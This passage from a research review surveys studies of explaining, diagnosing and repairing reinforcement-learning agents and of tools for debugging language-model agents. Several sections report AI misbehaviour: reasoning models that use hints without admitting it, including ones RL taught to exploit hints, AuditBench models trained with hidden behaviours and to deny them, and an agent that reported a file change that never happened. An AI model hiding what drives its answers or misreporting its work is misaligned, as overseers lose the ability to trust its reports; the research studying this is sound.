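| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

Participants did best when the explanation was a recording of the agent at play. No group saw the frames without an explanation or with ordinary video, so it is unclear whether the other three explanations misled people or simply told them nothing about the goal. With the reward forecast, people did better than guessing mainly because of the agent that tried to die, whose goal they identified 50.5 per cent of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so they only needed to look at the sign.

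With saliency maps, the most common answer for this agent, given 37 times out of 100, was that it wanted to eat dots. The most common answer was also wrong for the other three agents. Towers and colleagues take this as evidence that the parts of the screen people think are important differ from those that matter to the networks. The evidence is weak, because if people had guessed at random, the most common answer would still have been wrong for all four agents about one time in three.

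When people read descriptions of the agent's next action, their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They rated these descriptions almost as highly as the videos for understanding, although their answers were little better than chance. An accurate description of the next action can still fit several goals. Only 10 of the 48 answers that people marked "very confident" after reading a description were correct. With the videos, more confident answers were generally more accurate.

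### Agents that explain themselves in words

A written explanation can predict an agent's action correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) scores the prediction and the reason separately. In its example, a rescue agent moves south towards a room containing rubble. An explanation that the agent is heading for an unexplored room would predict the move correctly, so a reviewer who checked only the move would miss the error in the reason.

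Language models trained with RL often write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check whether the reasoning names what drove the answer. They add a hint to a question, such as a user's suggested answer, and when the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that they acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of such cases. Young also reports earlier results by Chen and colleagues, who found a rate of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and under 2 per cent where RL had taught a model to exploit the hints. These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that several changes to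 ordinary RL training made the stated reasoning more faithful on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75 per cent of the time. A reviewer has reason to follow up a fault that appears in the stated reasoning, but can't conclude that a model is sound because its reasoning shows none.

### How an incomplete explanation can still help

To help a reviewer pick out a flawed agent, an explanation only has to look different when the agent is flawed. The counterfactual pictures in the experiment by Olson and colleagues did so, although most of them were probably not true counterfactuals. Suppose a warning sign appears in the explanations of a share p of flawed agents and a share q of sound ones. A reviewer who starts with no idea which kind of agent this is and then sees the sign should believe that the agent is flawed with probability

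p / (p + q)

As an invented example, suppose half of the agents under review are flawed, and the reviewer looks for a sign of the flaw in each agent's explanation. If the sign appears for 30 per cent of flawed agents and 2 per cent of sound ones, an agent that shows it has a 94 per cent probability of being flawed. If it appears for 90 per cent of flawed agents and 80 per cent of sound ones, the probability is 53 per cent, and the reviewer has learned almost nothing. Maps that mark a tag whether or not the network relies on it resemble this second case. In the first case, the reviewer learns much less when the sign is absent than when it appears, because its absence lowers the probability of a flaw only from 50 to about 42 per cent.

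Reviewers can also use an incomplete explanation to check a suspicion. In the 2022 classifier study, people warned about possible shortcuts gave the shortcut network a median rating of 2 if they saw concept scores and 4 if they saw no explanation. The concept scores could help only because someone had already named the shortcut as a concept to test.

### A true symptom that misleads

A reviewer can be misled even by an explanation that is entirely accurate. Take the treasure-collecting agent that Rachum and colleagues plan to train with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. A large treasure is worth 10 points and a small one 1 point. Leaving aside anything the agent collects later, a treasure worth R points that is n steps away has a value to it of

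R × 0.3ⁿ

Suppose a small treasure is one step away and a large one is four steps away. The agent values the small one at 0.3 and the large one at about 0.08 (10 × 0.0081), so it takes the small one. With the correct discount factor, the values would be about 1 and 9.6.

Reward bars would show the agent's values exactly. A reviewer who saw a tiny bar for the large treasure might decide that the programmers had set its reward too low. This is a reasonable guess, because Rachum and colleagues plan another agent with exactly that fault. If the reviewer then raised the reward to 40 points and retrained the agent, the large treasure would be worth 0.32 from the same square, so the agent would go for it and the fault would seem fixed. But from one step farther away, the large treasure would be worth only 0.10, and the agent would again prefer a small one next to it. Rachum and colleagues predict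 that explanations showing symptoms like this will sometimes lead to worse repairs than no explanation would, though they have not yet tested this.

The reviewer could avoid this mistake by looking at a second position before changing anything. With both treasures one step away, the original agent would value the large one at 3 and the small one at 0.3. That is the correct ratio of ten to one, so the reward size can't be the problem, and the reviewer would have reason to look at how the agent treats distance.

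## Finding the cause and repairing the agent

A reviewer who has found a bad decision still has to work out what to change. Suppose a warehouse robot keeps driving past the shelf where it should stop. The program that trained it may contain a mistake, or the training may have been too narrow. The robot may also have learned its task well, but somebody has since moved the shelf, or the policy chooses to stop and a worn brake doesn't respond. These problems all look alike to someone watching the robot, but a worn brake only needs to be replaced, while a mistake in the training program means the robot has to be retrained.

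Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, define the problem of the worn brake so that software can work on it. A program has the record of what happened (Obs), the policy (π) and a simulator of the normal world (χ). It computes a number between 0 and 1,

consistent(Obs, π, χ)

which says how likely that record would be if every action had worked. If the number falls below a chosen threshold, the program looks for the action that failed. This is harder when the fault comes and goes, because the program then has to consider at every step both that the action worked and that it didn't. The paper supplies recorded runs of seven standard tasks for testing such programs. In these runs the policy is sound, and a reviewer who studied an explanation of it would find good reasons for an action that the agent never carried out.

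Three studies with people deal with the other causes.

### Working out what had changed

Two world models, networks that predict how the surroundings change, generated the pictures that Singh and colleagues showed to some of their 70 participants. The forward model estimates Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Many planning agents learn such a model anyway. Singh and colleagues added a reverse model, which estimates Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ), the probability of each previous state given the action and the state that followed. They trained it on the same recorded experience, played backwards and without the rewards.

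To explain a failure, the software starts from the action the user wanted. The forward model predicts where that action would have led, and the reverse model works back from there to a situation in which the robot would have taken that action. If the robot fails to collect milk because somebody has moved the cow, the picture might show the cow in its old place.

The robot had to make coffee in a small game world with invented recipes, so that participants could not rely on knowing how to make coffee. In each of four scenarios, the researchers changed something in the world, which made the robot fail or waste time. Participants named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it. Only one of the 16 combinations was correct, so guessing would succeed about 6 per cent of the time.

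| What the researchers had done | Correct with the pictures (37 people) | Correct without them (33 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved a needed object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked the way to a needed object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed a needed object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

All four differences are statistically significant, with p-values of 0.006 or less. The groups took about the same time, 3.55 minutes per scenario with the pictures and 3.68 without. Both groups had the most trouble when the missing object was one the recipe did not call for, perhaps because people who know a recipe check its ingredients first.

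However, people identified a change in the robot's surroundings. The robot's own defect was that it could not cope with change, which the researchers had caused deliberately by training each robot in a single world where nothing ever moved. Participants did not have to name this defect. A participant who spotted the missing cow could put it back and get coffee, but the robot would fail again the next time somebody moved something. Singh and colleagues designed the pictures for users who can't retrain a robot, and putting the cow back is a useful answer for them, but a developer would need to know that the training was too narrow.

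The researchers had also done some of the searching, since one of the four snapshots in each scenario showed the moment when the robot went off course. The comparison group had no picture of the original layout, and because each robot had known only one layout, an ordinary picture of it might have helped people as much as the generated one. A generated picture could be more useful for a robot trained in thousands of different kitchens, which has no single original layout to photograph, but it would also be harder to generate well.

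### Repairing a bot by editing its explanation

In the study by Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, people changed the agent itself. It was a bot that played a clone of *Super Mario Bros.*, and it had learned on the original first level. The researchers then built a level with unfamiliar situations in which it failed at three points:

- It ran into enemies when there were coins above it.
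- It tried to jump on enemies under a low platform, hit the platform and died.
- It jumped in circles for ever when it met an enemy trapped between a pipe and a platform.

A user could pause the game, go back to the frame where the trouble began, and ask why the bot acted as it did or why it didn't do something else. The software filled in a template sentence with the bot's action, the goal it served, how safe it was, and the two features of the situation that seemed to matter most. To find the goal, the software simulated the next two seconds and noted which type of reward grew most. For a "why not" question, it also looked for a change in the situation that would have made the bot take the action the user asked about.

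To repair the bot, the user edited the same sentence, changing the features, the action or the goal in drop-down menus. The software then trained the bot in a small practice area that matched the edited sentence. For the first few steps the bot had to take the suggested action. After that it mostly followed its old policy but acted at random 20 per cent of the time, a share that rose by 5 percentage points after each failure. It received a reward only for reaching the user's goal. Once the bot had succeeded three times, the software copied what the bot had learned into every situation with the chosen features. Each repair took about 5 to 30 seconds to compute.

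The 13 users were students and staff with no expertise in RL, though eight had a background in computer science. They spent 24.67 minutes on average fixing the three bugs. Twelve of them got the bot to the end of the level, and one could not fix the endless jumping. Only eight said they had been able to make all the changes they wanted, including changes to the bot's style of play.

The experiment had no comparison group, such as one given the repair form but no explanations, so it shows that people can repair this bot with this software but not how much the explanations helped. Every participant had played the game before and so knew that Mario should jump over an enemy. Nine of the 13 asked only why the bot had not done something else, so they already had a better action in mind and might have filled in the form just as well without reading the answer.

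Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also tried to fix the bugs themselves in a more traditional way, by changing the rewards and training again. They made eight new bots, which took three to seven hours each. Two of these bots still had all three bugs, and the other six had only the first. The researchers concluded that the first bug probably came from an inaccurate model of the game and the others from badly chosen rewards. This is a reasonable guess, but a new reward can also make up for a fault elsewhere. Users had repaired bugs whose causes the researchers could only infer, and the researchers acknowledge that they need a better way to understand what causes bugs and how their software removes them.

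A repair of this kind applies in every situation that matches the chosen features, so two repairs with conflicting goals can interfere with each other. Changing the bot's behaviour as a whole is also difficult, because each repair applies only in matching situations. The bot's input was a short list of named features, such as the distance to the nearest enemy, so a user could edit them in a menu, but an agent that learns from raw pictures has no such list.

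### Finding mistakes in the training program

Developers can watch the agent learn, which gives them evidence that other reviewers lack. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that runs alongside the training program and checks the agent's rewards, actions and network weights for signs of problems. For example, a learning agent normally tries many random actions at first and fewer as it improves. If the randomness falls too quickly, the agent may settle on a poor strategy, so RLExplorer warns the developer, describes the problem and suggests a fix.

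Fifteen developers with up to five years' experience of RL tested it on a program that learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. The researchers had put five faults into the program. Two were in the network's starting values, and one was in the rate at which random actions declined. The other two involved the target network, a second copy of the network that developers update only occasionally to keep learning stable. The program never updated this copy, and it used the copy to choose actions, which is the main network's job.

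Each developer searched by hand for 15 minutes and then with RLExplorer for another 10. They diagnosed an average of 0.87 faults by hand, with six of the 15 finding none, and 3.13 with RLExplorer. The paper's claim that RLExplorer finds 3.6 times more defects comes from these averages.

The ratio is hard to interpret because all the developers searched the same program twice, first by hand and then with the tool. They had already studied the code for a quarter of an hour when they started using the tool. Bouchoucha and colleagues gave everyone the same introduction and allowed less time with the tool, but neither measure removes the benefit of the first search. The order may also have lowered the tool's count, which included only newly found faults, because the developers had already found some of the five by hand. Counted that way, they had diagnosed an average of four of the five faults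 by the end. A fairer test would have had half the developers start with RLExplorer, or used a different program for each search.

The researchers also marked where the faults were in the code, to save time. The developers only had to say what was wrong at each marked place, but they still diagnosed fewer than one fault each by hand. Of the studies with people described here, this one gives the clearest sign that locating a fault and naming its cause are separate skills.

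RLExplorer has checks for all five kinds of fault in the experiment, so the results can't show how well it diagnoses other kinds. A test on code from the question-and-answer website Stack Overflow gives some idea. The tool correctly diagnosed 10 of 12 faults that people had asked about. It missed a wrong calculation of the discounted reward and a missing component in a network. It also warned about things the posts had not mentioned. The researchers checked these warnings by hand and thought most were relevant, but they had no reliable way to count false alarms.

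Most of this evidence disappears when training ends. A finished agent needs no target network and usually has no schedule of random actions, so someone who receives only the agent can see the effects of such a mistake but can't inspect the mistake itself. RLExplorer can also miss faults in what an agent learns. The CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the right instead of going to the coin, would probably have passed many of RLExplorer's checks, because its training went well by every measure the developers had.

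### Scoring explanations by the repairs they lead to

These three studies used different agents, faults and tasks, so their results can't show which explanations are most useful for repair. EvalXRL, a benchmark that Rachum and colleagues proposed in August 2026, is meant to make that comparison. It gives an AI coding agent (a language model that can read and run programs) a broken agent, one explanation method and the method's instructions. The coding agent may use the method repeatedly, change its settings to test an idea, edit the program and retrain the broken agent. It works in a sealed environment without internet access. A second environment, which the coding agent can't alter, scores the result.

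The score depends on how much of the lost performance the repair restores:

(P_post − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

P_broken is the performance of the broken agent, P_clean of a sound one, and P_post of the repaired one. Suppose the sound agent collects 50 points a game and the broken one 10. A repair that brings the broken agent to 40 points scores (40 − 10) / (50 − 10), or 0.75. The main score is limited to the range from 0 to 1, so the researchers also plan to report it without the limits. Otherwise a repair that left the agent at 6 points, worse than before, would look the same as one that had no effect.

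A capable coding agent might reach 30 points without any explanation, for a score of 0.5. The explanation method would then get credit only for the 0.25 it added. If another method led the coding agent to a repair worth 20 points, that method would score 0.25 and contribute −0.25. Rachum and colleagues expect at least one method to significantly lower the coding agent's score on at least one fault, compared with giving it no explanation. They also expect different methods to suit different faults, in which case no single ranking of methods would mean much.

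The benchmark will need more repetitions than the stated minimum of six to detect harm. The researchers list nine candidate faults and plan to start with three or four methods, which makes up to 36 combinations. With six paired runs, the smallest p-value that one of their suggested tests can give is 1 in 64. After the planned correction for 36 combinations, that is too large to identify any one combination as harmful, even if the explanation made things worse in all six runs. Ten runs could be enough. Rachum and colleagues intend to set the number after a pilot.

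The comparison with no explanation is especially important because the coding agent can read the source code. A discount factor of 0.3 looks odd to anyone who has seen many RL programs, so a coding agent might correct it without an explanation or any look at the RL agent's behaviour. The planned agents that must work in conditions they did not train for are better tests, because their code contains no error.

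EvalXRL presents a design but no results, and a later paper is to report the pilot. Automated repair is further along. Rachum and colleagues cite LEGIBLE, a 2025 method by Tappler and colleagues that diagnosed and corrected an agent's behaviour without retraining it. The method raised the agent's total reward on a driving task by up to 273 per cent, but it was not compared with a competing method.

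### Whether a coding agent can stand in for a person

Rachum and colleagues chose a coding agent because it is much cheaper and faster than recruiting people, and because such agents increasingly do this kind of work. They do not claim it reads explanations as a person would. They regard the benchmark as a filter until someone compares its results with those of human readers, which they suggest doing with about 12 people who can program.

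They argue that a method that fails to help a coding agent is unlikely to help a person, because the coding agent reads so literally. This is doubtful when the explanation is a picture. The volunteers who found the blind Space Invaders agent looked at highlighted screenshots and saw that the ship never moved. A language model might miss that pattern in the same images, or find it immediately in a table of coordinates that no person would want to read. Filtering methods this way could therefore discard some that work well for people.

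The coding agent may also recognise a fault from its training data. Rachum and colleagues mention a language model that was supposed to discover the parts of a well-known network circuit but could recite them from memory. They plan to include some new combinations of faults and check how much the coding agent can guess from a description alone. Results may also depend on how clearly a method's instructions are written. The planned faults leave out many that occur in real projects, such as errors in handling data.

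Earlier results are mixed. Rachum and colleagues cite work by De Bona and colleagues in which language models reached the same conclusions as people about explanations. They also cite a warning from Gao and colleagues that language models do not always reproduce the spread of human behaviour. Agreement on the overall ranking might be enough for choosing between explanation methods, but it would not be enough for estimating how many faults human reviewers miss.

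### Reviewing agents built on language models

Two studies from 2026 tested tools for people who debug language-model agents. Such an agent repeatedly uses a language model to choose its next action, then carries out that action with tools, for example by searching the web or editing a file. Developers usually look for the cause of a failure by reading the long written record the agent leaves.

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents this record as a conversation with one-sentence summaries and shows how the agent's files changed at each step. Hutter and Pradel divided 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates into two groups of six with similar experience. One group used AgentStepper, and the other read the original logs in a code editor. Everyone answered 14 questions about what an agent had done, then had 12 minutes to find each of two bugs in the programs that run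 the agents.

The groups understood the agent's behaviour about equally well, with median scores of 67 per cent for AgentStepper and 64 per cent for the logs. They differed more in finding bugs. AgentStepper users identified the bug in 6 of 10 attempts and log users in 2 of 12. The researchers left out one AgentStepper user who already knew the two agents. They describe the difference as statistically significant for each bug, but three of five AgentStepper users found each one, compared with one of six log users. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least that large in AgentStepper's favour would still occur by chance about one time in five. For both bugs together, the figure is about one in twenty if each attempt counts as independent, which is an optimistic assumption because the same people attempted both.

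One of the bugs shows how AgentStepper could have helped. A program-repair agent reported that it had changed a file, but the change never took effect. The log contained the success message, while AgentStepper also showed that the file had not changed. The display made the effect of the fault visible, as in the experiments with hint pixels and a missing ship.

Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 12 developers look for failures in a team of five cooperating agents that had answered questions wrongly. Their tool, DiLLS, summarises the agents' run at three levels: the overall plan, the actions in it and the individual operations. Each developer spent 20 minutes on one case with DiLLS and 20 on another with a simplified version that showed only the operations. On average, they reported 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the simplified version, and rated their confidence at 4.50 and 3.42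 out of 5 respectively.

Nobody knows how many of those reports were right, because the researchers had no list of the real failures. They asked the developers to point to evidence for each report. With DiLLS, all three people who reviewed the same case agreed on 58 per cent of the reported failures, compared with 20 per cent with the simpler version. But DiLLS marks actions as completed or failed, and people who follow the same marks will agree whether or not the marks are correct. The developers proposed solutions but did not try them, so the study did not test repair either.

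*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with hidden behaviours that researchers trained into them, some of which the models also learned not to admit. An AI agent tries to discover each behaviour using different sets of tools. Tools that did well when tested alone often failed to improve the agent's results. The most effective tools only questioned the model and studied its answers, using other language models to write a wide variety of prompts. Tools that examine a model's internal workings could also help, but less.

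The way researchers had implanted a behaviour also had a large effect on how hard the models were to audit. Models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples, and better training against confessing made auditing harder still. A tool's success rate therefore depends heavily on who made the faults and how, as it did with the enlarged bugs in Tug of War.

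### What carries over to small RL agents

The gap between how well a tool performs on its own and how well an investigator performs with it is the finding most likely to apply to RL agents, because it concerns the use of tools in general. A saliency method can pass every technical test of accuracy and still not help a reviewer who doesn't know which frame to apply it to. The AAR/AI experiment showed the same difficulty in people, since everyone had the same search tree but those with a better procedure found far more in it. A tool for finding causes should therefore be tested with the people who will use it and compared against a group without such a tool.

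Varied prompts have worked for language models, and the RL counterpart is to put the agent in many situations and watch what it does. Moving the coin in CoinRun would reveal more about that agent's goal than most pictures of its network. But an RL agent needs a simulator that can produce each new situation, whereas a language model accepts any text as a prompt. Somebody also has to decide which situations are worth producing.

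The results from AgentStepper and DiLLS transfer less well because users of these tools read plans, messages and error reports in ordinary language, which a small game-playing network doesn't produce. The closest equivalent is a planning agent's search tree, which records predictions but not what the agent was trying to do.

The bugs in Hutter and Pradel's study were in ordinary program code, so a developer who found one could correct it and run the agent again. But correcting a learned policy usually means more training. Results vary between training runs, so a developer who changes a reward and gets a better agent may have been lucky. To check the diagnosis, the developer has to train several agents with the change and several without it. The developer also has to look for new faults in whichever agent goes into use.
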